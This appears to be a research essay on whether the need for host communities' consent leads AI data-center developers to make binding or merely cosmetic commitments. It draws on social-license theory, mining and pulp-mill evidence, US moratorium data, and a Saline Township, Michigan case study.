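# Does needing community consent make AI developers' safety commitments substantive or cosmetic?

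## What a social license is, and what would make a commitment substantive

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run them in data centers, which are buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Training a leading model occupies these chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards takes many more chips. Some developers build their own data centers, while others rent space or computing time from companies that do. Either way, each data center needs a site in a town or county where people already live.

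A data center needs local water, electricity and land. *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) adds a fourth requirement, the willingness of a community to host a building whose main benefits often go to people elsewhere. The law gives local bodies a say over much of this. Rules vary, but in the United States a builder usually needs the local government to zone or rezone the land, approve a site plan and issue building permits. A water utility, often municipal, has to agree to supply the site. The electric utility has to connect it, and an environmental agency usually has to permit the exhaust from backup diesel generators. Many builders also ask for a tax break, which a local body can refuse, though they could build without it.

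By 2026 many communities had used these powers to reject or suspend data center projects. The power to refuse gives a host community (the residents and local government of the place where a facility is or would be built) something to bargain with, and it gives companies a reason to make promises. A company that needs a town's consent may bind itself to do things it would not otherwise have done, or it may look for the smallest gesture that will get the permit approved.

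A "social license to operate" is the continuing acceptance of a project by the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. Much of the research on mining and energy companies concerns this kind of license, which no office issues. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from a legal license, which a company holds by obeying the laws and regulations on its activities, and a political license, which is the government's approval. A mine can have every permit and the support of the national government while the villages around it want it gone. The three licenses overlap more for data centers, because the neighbors elect the council that votes on the zoning. Residents who object can sometimes block the legal license itself, which villagers near a mine often could not.

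### Where the term came from

Most histories credit the phrase "social license" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold-mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a World Bank conference in March 1997. Breakey (2023) writes in *The Social Licence to Operate* that Cooney had noticed that people near a mine, sometimes with help from international campaign groups, could disrupt an operation even if it was legal and had the central government's support. A company therefore needed its neighbors' acceptance as well.

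Other writers credit Henson Moore, who used the phrase in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that both attributions are wrong. Moore told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not invented the phrase. The oldest use of the exact words that Vanclay found is in Florence Hamrick's doctoral thesis about colleges, which she defended in November 1995. John Colligan, a director at Shell, spoke of the risk of losing the license in June 1996. That August, Don Argus, the head of National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks had only a tenuous hold on theirs. None of the three treated the phrase as new, which suggests that it was already in use.

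The phrase "licence to operate", without the word "social", is older still. The final report of a Royal Society of Arts inquiry into British business, which ran from 1993 to 1995, used it fourteen times to mean public confidence in a company's legitimacy. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he recalled hearing the idea in 1992 from Robert Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was current in the extractive industries. Another possible origin is chemical companies' dealings with the neighbors of their plants, but nobody knows who used the phrase first.

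Most of the early users in Vanclay's collection are executives, or people who advised or reported on them. The phrase drew suspicion almost from the start. In November 1996 a columnist for the British magazine *Investors Chronicle* remarked that United Utilities, which claimed to follow the inquiry's principles, had an unusually long list of public-relations advisers. A year later the new chief executive of MacMillan Bloedel, a Canadian forestry company, wanted a strategy to improve its "social licence". The managers could not find a definition, so they made up their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

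### Levels of acceptance

In mining, the phrase "social license" became part of risk management. Joyce and Thomson (2000), in *Earning a social licence to operate*, compared conflict with local people to the environmental liabilities that had surprised companies in the 1970s, and argued that companies should calculate this risk in every project assessment and manage it. They cited the Bougainville copper mine in Papua New Guinea, which closed in the late 1980s because of conflict.

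In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, both consultants to the industry, replaced the single license with a scale of four levels. At the lowest level, the community withholds or withdraws the license. At the second, acceptance, people put up with the project, and at the third, approval, they favor it. At the highest, which Thomson and Boutilier call psychological identification, residents regard the project as partly their own. A threshold separates each level from the next. To win acceptance, a company must appear legitimate, which means keeping to the community's rules. To win approval, it must be credible, which it achieves largely by formally negotiating who is responsible for what. Identification requires trust, meaning that people are willing to be vulnerable to what the company does next.

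On this scale, negotiated commitments belong to the step from acceptance to approval, but a company needs only acceptance to build. If toleration is enough to get the permits, the company has little immediate reason to seek approval.

The scale is less helpful for deciding whose acceptance counts. Stuart and colleagues point out that almost every project faces several groups with different norms and expectations, so there is no single license to hold. A farmer who sells land for a data center and a family who will hear its cooling fans may be at opposite ends of the scale, and there is no formula for weighing one's acceptance against the other's.

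### An industry's shield, or a community's power

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that the idea of a social license has mainly served the mining industry. Their evidence is *Breaking New Ground*, a landmark 2002 report on mining and sustainable development, which portrayed an industry that the public distrusted and opposition groups threatened. They find that the notion of a social license in that report was a response to opposition and a way to keep the industry viable. They grant that it raised the profile of social issues within the industry, but argue that it gave companies no plan for working with communities on development and no way to restore lost confidence. In a later chapter, they write that the pressure behind the idea came from strong demand for minerals at a time when public outrage was damaging companies' reputations and putting their hold on mine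 sites at risk.

A manager who sees a social license only as a matter of business risk asks what could stop the project, and can overlook a good deal of harm. According to the *Glossary of terms* from the University of Queensland's Sustainable Minerals Institute, some scholars avoid the term "social license" because they think this narrow focus makes the people with the fewest resources more likely to carry the burden. Breakey argues that, on this view, a company only has to avoid demonstrably losing a social license where the loss would hurt the business, and does not have to hold one at all.

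Glückler and Gutiérrez (2025) write in *Social license to operate* that companies frequently try to appease local people with visible projects that attract media attention, while pollution, unemployment and the unequal division of wealth continue. A manager they interviewed described companies that work only on education, even where people may need something else more.

Breakey also supplies the main reply to Owen and Kemp. Whoever coined the phrase, it described a power that local and international groups already had, to impose serious costs on an operation or stop it. The case of Esquel, a town in Argentina, shows that this power is more than public relations. The provincial government had refused to give residents the environmental assessment of a planned mine, saying it was "too technical" for them. Glückler and Gutiérrez recount that 81 percent voted against the project in a 2003 referendum.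 The vote had no legal force, but it halted the mine, and the province then banned open-pit mining.

Esquel's residents had power that many communities lack. In *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence*, Boutilier argues that scholars talk past one another because they have different balances of power in mind. Under a dictatorship, a company needs no social license because the threat of force is enough to let it operate. Where business dominates, companies can in effect grant themselves the license over the objections of weaker groups. Where civic groups dominate, activists hold a veto in practice, and a company that ignores them fails. Boutilier places Canada in this last category and Australia closer to the business-dominated one.

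On this account, Owen and Kemp can be right about why companies took up the idea, and Breakey can be right about what forced them to. Neither point settles how a company responds to pressure. When opposition costs a company money, it has a reason to end that opposition, which it can do by removing the grievance or by placating, dividing or outlasting the people who have it.

Vanclay writes that protest shows a social license is missing, but the absence of protest does not show that people have granted one. Glückler and Gutiérrez write that people may stay silent because they are afraid, do not know what the project will do to them, or depend on the company for work.

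Open consent also has limits as evidence. The philosopher Tim Dare argues in *The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023) that a community's acceptance is one consideration among several and cannot by itself settle whether a practice ought to go ahead. He is skeptical of most attempts to derive a moral license from the fact of acceptance. A community with a veto may also charge for its consent. Colton, Corscadden and colleagues warn in *Energy Projects, Social Licence, Public Acceptance and Regulatory Systems in Canada* (2016) that the threat of obstruction can extract payments out of proportion to a project's impacts. An energy-industry body funded their work, but the point does not depend on the funding.

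### Five tests for a promise

Since acceptance is such uncertain evidence, it makes more sense to examine the commitment itself. A substantive commitment is specific and lasting. It requires the company to give something up, outsiders can check it, and breaking it carries a penalty. A cosmetic commitment improves the company's standing without constraining its conduct.

Each part of the first definition is a test. A promise is specific if it includes an amount, an act or a date, so that two people who disagree about whether the company kept it could settle the matter. It is costly if the company must spend or give up something it would otherwise have kept; a promise to do what the company had already planned, or what the law already requires, changes nothing. Outsiders can check it if they can get the facts without relying on the company's word. It carries a penalty if somebody else can make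 the company pay, or stop, when it breaks the promise. It lasts if it still holds after construction, when the company has its permits and no longer needs the council's vote.

A hypothetical company makes two promises. In a contract with a county, it agrees that its data center will draw no more than 300,000 gallons of drinking water on any day. The county's meter measures the flow, each day over the limit costs $50,000, and the limit binds any owner for as long as the building operates. On its website, the company says it will "thoroughly test our most powerful models for serious risks before release".

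| Test | The water promise | The model-testing promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it specific? | Yes: gallons per day | No: "thoroughly", "most powerful" and "serious" have no fixed meaning |
| Is it costly? | Yes, if the building would otherwise draw more | Doubtful: the company may run such tests already, and it has not promised to act on the results |
| Can outsiders check it? | Yes: the county reads the meter | No: the company runs the tests and chooses what to publish |
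| Does breach carry a penalty? | Yes: $50,000 a day | No |
| Does it outlast construction? | Yes: it binds later owners too | No: the company can reword the page at any time |

Whether a promise is substantive depends mostly on its wording. A promise to be "a responsible steward of local water" would be no more substantive than the announcement about testing. To make a promise about testing substantive, a developer could name the abilities it will test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, give an outside laboratory access to each model before release, and agree to withhold any model that scores above a stated level. It would also have to sign the promise with somebody who could enforce it, and the terms would have to cover later models.

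Even the water promise might not change what the company does. If the building's cooling system recycles its water and needs only 50,000 gallons a day, a limit of 300,000 wouldn't require the company to use less, and the county can find that out only by reading the engineering plans. The penalty may also be too small. A company that broke the limit every day would owe about $18 million a year, which the owner of a data center worth several billion dollars might pay rather than cut its water use.

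A promise can also pass these tests without addressing the harm. For example, the company could sign a binding contract to pay for a school gymnasium and its upkeep for thirty years, with damages if it stops, but that would do nothing for a neighbor whose well runs dry.

### Local commitments and model-safety commitments

The two invented promises differ in subject as well as quality. The limit on water is a local commitment, a promise about a facility's effects on its surroundings, such as water, noise, power bills or taxes. The announcement about testing is a model-safety commitment, a promise about how a developer tests, secures, aligns, releases or pauses its AI models. Aligning a model means trying to make it pursue the aims its developers and users intend, rather than others it happened to pick up in training. This is difficult because developers shape a model's behavior through examples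 and feedback instead of writing it out rule by rule, so a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use.

A community could win every local commitment it asked for, such as quieter fans and a smaller water bill, without changing the models. Living beside the data center also gives residents no special reason to ask for changes to the models. If a model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack, the victims may be anywhere, and people in the host county are no more exposed than anyone else. Residents who use their bargaining power to ask for model testing have less left to protect their own water. Verhulst and Chwalisz describe local impacts on water and ecosystems, energy demand, health and land use, but do not include the behavior of the models among them.

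Commitments about AI safety are also harder for a county to enforce than commitments about local effects. A county can measure water use with a meter, but it has no comparable instrument for a model, and few counties employ anyone who could judge a safety test. A planning board's authority covers the use of land, so it routinely sets conditions on noise, but a condition on the release of software would be legally doubtful. The applicant may also not be an AI developer. A builder that plans to rent out the finished data halls can promise quieter fans, but it has no say in how its tenant tests a model.

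## How communities gain leverage over data centers, and how they lose it

A community's leverage over a data center comes from what the developer still needs from the community. At first the developer needs land, several permits and often a tax break. Once the building is running, the developer needs very little that a town council can take away. A town's chance of winning a commitment therefore depends a good deal on when residents learn of the project and how quickly their officials act.

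### From site search to operation

A developer first looks for land near power lines and fiber-optic cables, often confidentially and through consultants. Residents cannot refuse a project they don't know about, but a council can decide in advance what it will accept. Officials in Prineville, Oregon, set aside land for economic development decades before Facebook arrived. Councils can use the same planning powers to keep data centers out, for example with a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to approving or building a type of project. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found that more than half of the counties with restrictions had no data center project on record when they adopted their first restriction.

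Next the developer approaches officials about land, utility connections and taxes, and may ask them to keep the talks secret. Officials can refuse to provide public land, grant tax breaks or keep the talks secret. In Delhi Township, Michigan, the manager said that officials "have not, and will not, sign any non-disclosure agreements", according to CBS News' *Delhi Township officials say they knew nothing about Holt-area data center plan* (2026). Some officials refuse to negotiate at all. *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* (House, 2026) reports that one township turned against a proposal within three days of hearing it. Other officials commit the town before residents can object. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents learned that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. They pressed for a pause on data centers, and the council adopted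 one.

After a data center is announced, residents can threaten to vote officials out and can fill the room at hearings. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York, describes a May 2026 meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, where more than 350 people turned out against a proposed 300-megawatt data center. The town board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium. Residents can do this only if they hear about the project in time. In counties with at least three local news outlets, journalists had covered 60 percent of projects by the month the projects first appeared in Miklian's records, compared with 40 percent in counties with fewer outlets. Reporters in 15 counties gave the date of an upcoming hearing or vote, with a median notice of 12 days.

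The town then decides on permits, and it has more freedom to refuse some than others. A council asked to rezone farmland can usually refuse for broad policy reasons, while a planning commission reviewing a site plan mostly checks whether the plan follows existing rules. In October 2026, the planning commission of Van Buren Township, near Detroit, approved the site plan for a Google data center that would use up to a gigawatt of power. *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) called this the last major permitting hurdle.

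Once a town has approved a data center, it can enforce the conditions it set but usually cannot reconsider its approval, either during construction or after the center opens. For example, it can measure the noise and fine the owner if the permit allows it. The town gets to decide again only if the owner wants something new, such as another building or a longer tax break. A developer that builds a campus in phases may therefore need the council's approval several times, unless it gets the whole site approved at once, in which case it may never need the council again.

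### The obsolescing bargain

The best-known theory of bargaining between companies and their hosts, which Raymond Vernon set out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), predicts that the host gains leverage after the company builds. Before a mining company invests in a country, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and light rules. Once the company has dug the mine and built a smelter, it cannot take them away, and it will keep operating as long as the mine earns more than it costs to run. The government can then raise taxes or demand a share of the profits, and the original bargain becomes obsolete. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe this as the company's assets turning into hostages.

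*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* reports strong evidence for the theory in mining and oil, but its own data, on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries, did not show the same built-in shift of power toward the host. A data center resembles both kinds of industry. Nobody can move the building, but the chips inside it become outdated within several years, and an owner who dislikes how a town behaves can install the next generation somewhere else.

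The bigger difference is that Vernon was writing about national governments, which can change the tax law or take over a mine. An American town works under state law, which limits how it can tax a business and usually protects a builder that already has its permits. Under this protection, called vested rights, the builder may finish under the rules that applied when it got the permit, even if the council later changes them. The company's money is stuck in the town, as Vernon's theory requires, but the town has few lawful ways to threaten it.

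A town's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose from a refusal and on whether the town can still refuse. The potential loss grows as the developer pays for land options, engineering and utility agreements. The town can refuse until it grants the last approval over which it has a real choice, and after that its power to refuse mostly disappears. Leverage should therefore peak shortly before that approval.

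Using leverage at that point is also risky, because a developer with so much at stake has a reason to sue, and officials who have privately supported the project have a reason to defend what they agreed to. A town that wants to stop the project may do better to act earlier, while the developer can still leave without losing much money. Waiting makes more sense for a town that is willing to host the data center but wants better terms.

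### Do early restrictions stop construction?

Miklian studied this timing by matching 2,191 US data center projects, compiled from four public sources, to 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted by October 2026. Of those restrictions, 534 (89%) date from 2026.

Councils tend to act soon after an announcement or not at all. Miklian followed 274 counties from before their first recorded announcement. Thirty-three adopted their first restriction in the six months beginning with the month of the announcement, nine more in the next six months, and twelve in the second year. About one county in a thousand adopts its first restriction in any given month. In the six months beginning with an announcement, the monthly chance was about 1.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

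To examine whether early action by councils works, Miklian took 898 projects with a known announcement month and compared the 110 whose county adopted a restriction within six months with the other 788. Construction had started on 18 of the 110 (16 percent) and 370 of the 788 (47 percent).

Most of that difference may be unrelated to the restrictions. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, so few of them had time to break ground by October. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap shrank to 7.89 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from 16.75 points fewer starts to 1.99 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect.

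Some of the apparent successes also involved projects that developers cancelled before the restriction. By October, developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. The restriction came first in only eight of these cases, the cancellation came first in ten, and both fell in the same month in six. The comparison group also mixes counties that acted late with counties that never acted, so the result cannot show that a moratorium in the third month works better than one in the ninth.

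Miklian had expected early restrictions to do most where residents had organized beforehand. The data pointed the other way:

| Projects under an early restriction | Construction started | Adjusted difference from other projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition on record before the restriction | 17 of 71 | 1.35 points fewer starts |
| No opposition on record before the restriction | 1 of 39 | 20.16 points fewer starts |

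The two groups differ by 18.81 points, with an interval of 6.67 to 31.12 that excludes zero. It seems unlikely that protest helps data centers get built. Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to organize against, but also exempts the project from a moratorium that covers only new applications. In March 2026, for example, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers for 180 days after residents pressed for it. Two projects already in the permitting process, an expansion by DC Blox and an "AI Factory" by Nebius, could continue under the old rules.

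This explanation fits the theory of vested rights, but there are other explanations. Councils that act before anyone protests may be facing weaker proposals that would have failed anyway. The records of opposition are also poor. When language models checked 100 entries from one of the trackers Miklian used, they found full support for the named group in seven and partial support in ten. A county with "no opposition on record" may have had opposition that nobody recorded. I would not conclude from 39 projects that residents should avoid organizing.

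On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centers. The side that wanted to restrict or reject data centers won all 42, with between 60 and 88 percent of the vote and a median of 77 percent. Thirty-two of the questions were binding. Most of the places had voted Republican in the 2024 presidential election, but the Democratic ones voted the same way. Places where somebody manages to get a data center onto the ballot are probably more hostile than average, though winning every vote is still remarkable. Residents will often refuse a data center if they get the chance, but these results don't show whether their refusal holds up.

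### Saline Township refuses, and then settles

Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, had 2,277 residents when the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone 575 acres of farmland. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later.

Their case rested on a Michigan rule against "exclusionary zoning". Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that a township can break this rule if its zoning code has a category for a use but no land where that use is allowed. Saline Township had an industrial category, which the company's lawyers called "mere window dressing", but no industrial land.

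The township's attorneys warned that the landowners might add a claim for damages. According to Planet Detroit (2025), a local news site, one resident complained that the lawyers had scared the board with a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, had called such an outcome "rare" but "not impossible". A judgment of that size would have cost the township about $22,000 per resident. After a two-hour closed meeting, the board voted 4–1 to settle, with its supervisor, James Marion, voting against.

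The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. It limits the data center to 250 acres and its noise to 55 decibels, bars the use of water for cooling, and requires the developer to restore the land if the facility closes. Related Digital also owed $8 million for fire services, $4 million for preserving farmland and $2 million for community projects. WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) adds that the company must pay to fix neighbors' wells if its operations make them run dry.

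Several of these promises are specific and enforceable in court, unlike most corporate pledges. Their cost to the company is less clear. Related Digital had already planned an air-cooling system, so the ban on using water for cooling may have changed little. The company also advertised at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million a year for schools, but its spokesperson described this money as tax revenue. The one-time payments total $14 million. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the developer's law firm, the financing that closed in April 2026 was for a $16 billion campus. The payments are less than 0.1% of that amount.

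Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and argued that a defeat in court would have left the township without any of these protections. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the board should have asked for far more or fought on, and said the sum was "probably a joke for them". Both could be right, since the township's weak legal position limited what it could demand, but the developer also wanted to start quickly and might have paid more to avoid a trial.

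Lucas also said that the vote to settle was not a vote of support, and Marion said most of the township still opposed the project. Related Digital was able to build because it had a legal license, even though it lacked a social license.

Residents then looked for other decisions they could still influence. Some protested against the electric utility DTE's contract to supply the site as the state's utility regulator prepared to hear from the public (Michigan Public, 2025). The regulator approved the contract. A neighbor, Kathryn Haushalter, asked to join the court case, arguing that the board had not voted in public to settle. A judge refused her request in February 2026, Planet Detroit reported. The hearing dealt only with her right to take part, not whether the settlement was valid, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ (2026). By June, builders had broken ground on what *Walbridge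 breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) described as OpenAI and Oracle's campus.

Related Digital had not publicly named its customer when the board settled, so the board would have had nobody to ask for a promise about AI models, even if it had wanted one.

Lucas pointed out that other communities may be better able to resist, since Saline Township's trouble came from having no industrial land. A township that had already zoned a suitable site would have had a better defense against the lawsuit, but it would also have had to accept that somebody might build there.

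### States can strengthen a community's hand or take over the decision

States have leverage over data centers that small townships lack. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, the first statewide pause on large data centers. The order requires the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for data centers that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more, about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. It responded to rapid growth. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that data centers requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May, and that more than 8 gigawatts of this had joined the queue in 2025.

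New York's statewide moratorium on data centers pauses only those state environmental permits that leave officials some discretion, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains. A project that needs only local approvals may be able to go ahead, and so may one whose state application was already complete. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. The order sets no deadline for the study, although CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) described a one-year halt to building. Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises developers, lists unsettled questions, including whether a governor can do this by order and whether developers who have already invested heavily have vested rights.

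The New York legislature, which wanted stricter limits, had passed a one-year moratorium in June on siting, building or opening new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. In early December, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a bill with stringent rules was on its way to the governor and that legislators were rallying for her to sign it. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay.

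A state can also weaken its towns' leverage through preemption, the use of state law to limit what local governments may decide. Miklian counts 438 state bills on data centers, most of them active in 2025 or 2026. Not all of these bills limit local power, and some that do are meant to stop data centers. The Rockefeller Institute lists a Georgia bill that would forbid local governments from permitting any data center until December 2028. A Pennsylvania bill would instead authorize municipalities to prohibit them. The Georgia bill would temporarily protect towns that oppose data centers, but towns willing to host one on strict terms would lose their chance to negotiate.

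Some projects proceed without the town's consent. In August 2026 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory went ahead with a $1.2 billion computing center in Ypsilanti Township while local officials vowed to fight it (Gardner, 2026, *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*). The federal government could go further. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that the Trump administration has signaled it is willing to override states' objections and use federal land.

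### Moving to the next county

A developer that loses in one place can try another. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line into Mississippi. People in Memphis lost their say over the project, but the institute argues that they still share air and water with it. The institute gives this as one reason for a national moratorium.

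Depp (2026) argues from a free-market perspective in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that demand for computing remains after a town says no, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere" and the town loses the tax revenue and any influence over the design. AI Now concludes that restrictions should be wider and Depp concludes that there should be fewer, but they agree that one town's refusal does little to reduce the number of data centers.

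Developers also propose more projects than they will build. Depp reports that about 1,800 projects, most of them data centers, were waiting to connect to the Texas grid, with combined requests for more than five times the state's record peak demand. Many of these are speculative. Schneier and Sanders argue that opposition works best against early proposals that were unlikely to succeed anyway, while well-funded, late-stage projects can overcome it, as happened in Saline Township. In their view, AI companies can tolerate losing a good share of their proposals. I think this is broadly right for 2026, although it would become less true if good sites became scarce.

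Only about one in seven American counties had a restriction on data centers by October 2026, but the share was 27 percent among the 703 counties where developers had proposed one. Miklian's figures suggest that councils may also copy their neighbors. In the three months after a neighboring county with a shared opposition group adopted a restriction, five of 54 monthly observations ended in a first restriction, far above the usual rate, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Moving to another county also takes a developer time, and the delay can be serious if it has to start again in the queue for electricity.

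Before a company commits to a site, it rarely needs any one community's consent, as long as enough communities with available electricity and land agree soon enough. Nobody has yet tracked refused projects to see how often they reappear, where they go, or whether the next town gets better or worse terms.

A developer's ability to build elsewhere weakens some towns more than others. Residents who want no data center get what they want if the developer leaves, so a threat to leave gives them no reason to back down. A town that wants binding commitments needs the developer to stay, and it can ask for no more than the developer would lose by going elsewhere. If the next county is just as suitable and asks for nothing, that may be very little. Neighboring towns could get more by agreeing on the same minimum terms, or by having the state set them, because the developer would then have to go much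 further to avoid them.

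## When the cost of conflict makes a company change its conduct

The more a developer would lose if a town refused consent, the more it should be willing to spend to win residents over, but it may spend the money on something other than reducing the harm they object to. The best evidence on what companies choose comes from mines, pulp mills and other natural-resource industries, which have faced local opposition for decades.

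### What conflict costs a mine

For *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (2014), Franks, Davis and colleagues interviewed 45 people, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies, and analyzed 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts over mines. Opponents blockaded the project in 25 cases, people died in 21, and the company suspended or abandoned the project in 15.

The interviewees named delay as the most frequent cost. Several reported that a major mine, which takes $3 billion to $5 billion to build, loses roughly $20 million for every week that conflict holds up production. This is a loss in net present value, or what the mine's future earnings are worth today. The owner can still mine the ore, but has to wait longer to be paid for it. The public accounts of one Latin American mine show a similar weekly cost, with a nine-month delay during construction in 2010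 adding $750 million to the project's costs.

Conflict costs a company much less at the start of a project. Stopping an early exploration camp costs about $10,000 a day and stopping a drilling program up to $50,000, compared with nearly $3 million for the major mine. The greatest losses come from projects that companies have to give up. In 2006, three years after the referendum in Esquel, the developers of the mine there wrote off $379 million.

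Managers often don't know how much they are losing. One company reviewed about a dozen of its projects and attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years to "nontechnical" risks, which included slow permits and national politics as well as local conflict. The figure excluded senior staff time, which interviewees said was the cost companies most often overlook. Another company assumed that managing such risks would take 5 percent of a senior manager's time, but in one Asia-Pacific country it took 35 to 50 percent.

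Some companies do change their plans. At Quellaveco, in southern Peru, farmers feared that Anglo American's proposed copper mine would take their water, and protests halted investment. A newly elected regional government then arranged talks, and the company agreed to take water from other sources and to restore the course of the region's main river after the mine closes. The redesign helped raise the project's estimated cost from $3.3 billion to $5 billion, so this promise easily passes the test of costing the company something.

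Franks and colleagues found that companies were more likely to withdraw or redesign a project when conflict came early. When it came later, they tended to adjust the existing design or add social programs, which compensate people for harm without reducing it. This gives a town another reason to bargain before it grants its last approval.

Companies can also treat conflict as an ordinary expense. One project's construction budget included a 50 percent margin for possible delays caused by community conflict. Franks and colleagues warn that a company may get better at counting the cost of conflict without addressing the grievances behind it. They chose their 50 cases partly for the information available and partly from their own fieldwork, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often conflict leads to a redesign like Quellaveco's.

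### What local support is worth to investors

Share prices suggest that investors take these risks seriously. In *Spinning Gold*, Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey (2014) studied 26 gold mines owned by 19 companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2008. They estimated the value of each mine's gold from its reserves, extraction costs and the gold price, and compared this with the company's market value. An extra dollar of gold in the ground added only about 28 cents to the company's market value.

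To find out whether conflict explained the discount, they coded more than 50,000 events from news reports about the mines. Each event was something one party did to or said about another, and they scored it from −10 for extreme conflict to +10 for close cooperation. They then marked down the value of the gold where relations were bad or where the national government faced few checks on changing its policies. This cut the unexplained discount to between 13 and 37 percent. In a 2011 draft of the paper, adjusting for relations alone raised the 28 cents to about 52, and adjusting for political checks alone raised it to about 46, so local relations account for only part of the change.

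Henisz and colleagues tested whether higher share prices led to better relations, rather than the reverse, and found no sign that they did. But the sample is small, and each company had only one to three mines, so trouble at a single mine mattered a great deal. Losing one data center would hardly affect a company with hundreds.

The scores also don't record why people cooperate. A report of a mayor praising the company for a new gymnasium and a report of the mayor signing a strict limit on pollution would both count as cooperation. *Spinning Gold* therefore gives good evidence that support is worth money to a company, but no evidence that the company has to change its conduct to get it.

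### Choosing between a gesture and a binding commitment

Suppose that a company would lose an amount L if a town blocked its project. The company can make a gesture, which costs g and lowers the chance of being blocked by r. Or it can make a binding commitment, which costs b and lowers the chance by s. The gesture is worth rL − g to the company on average, and the binding commitment is worth sL − b. The binding commitment pays better when

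(s − r)L > b − g

The left side is the extra loss the company can expect to avoid by binding itself, and the right side is the extra cost of doing so.

In an invented example, the company would lose $500 million, about as much as the major mine loses in 25 weeks of delay. A gesture costs $10 million. A binding commitment costs $60 million and lowers the chance of being blocked by 25 percentage points. The better choice depends on how well the gesture works:

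| Choice | Cost | Cut in the chance of being blocked | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding commitment | $60 million | 25 points | $125 million | $65 million |
| Gesture that persuades few people | $10 million | 10 points | $50 million | $40 million |
| Gesture that persuades many people | $10 million | 20 points | $100 million | $90 million |

The company does equally well with either choice if the gesture lowers the chance of a refusal by 15 points. At 10 points, it does better to bind itself. At 20 points, it does better with the gesture, even though the binding commitment is still more likely to prevent a refusal.

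A larger possible loss does not always make a company bind itself. When the gesture is worth 10 points, a company that stands to lose less than $100 million does nothing, because the gesture costs more than it saves. Between $100 million and about $333 million, the company makes the gesture, and above that it binds itself. When the gesture is worth 20 points, the company prefers it to the binding commitment until the possible loss reaches $1 billion. If the gesture works as well as the binding commitment, the company will choose the gesture over the commitment however much it stands to lose. Growing opposition can therefore lead companies to make gestures before they make substantive commitments, or instead of making them.

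Pressure pushes a company toward a binding commitment rather than a gesture only if the community can tell the two apart. A town can improve its chances by hiring an engineer to read the plans or a lawyer to read the contract, since both make an empty promise less persuasive. This may cost less than organizing more opposition, and it has a larger effect in the example. Lowering the value of the gesture from 20 points to 10 changes the company's choice, while doubling the company's possible loss to $1 billion only makes the two choices equal.

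Residents may understand that a payment will leave the noise unchanged and still prefer it to a change in the company's conduct. The company may also need to persuade officials rather than residents. In Saline Township, the board settled although its supervisor said most residents were still opposed. And the company acts on the loss its managers expect from conflict, which may be well below the real one.

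### Pulp mills cleaned up what people could smell

*Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) gives some idea of when token gestures fail. It covers 14 pulp mills in Washington State, Georgia, British Columbia, Australia and New Zealand, all using the same basic technology. It draws on about 70 interviews, mostly with mill and head-office managers but also with regulators and environmental campaigners. Pulp is a hard test for social pressure because the business is very competitive and customers rarely pay more for a cleaner product.

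Most of the mills had nevertheless done more than the law required. On average, the nine mills in the United States and Canada with comparable records discharged less than 40 percent of the amount their permits allowed for two common water pollutants. They did this partly to leave a safety margin against accidental violations and partly in response to their neighbors.

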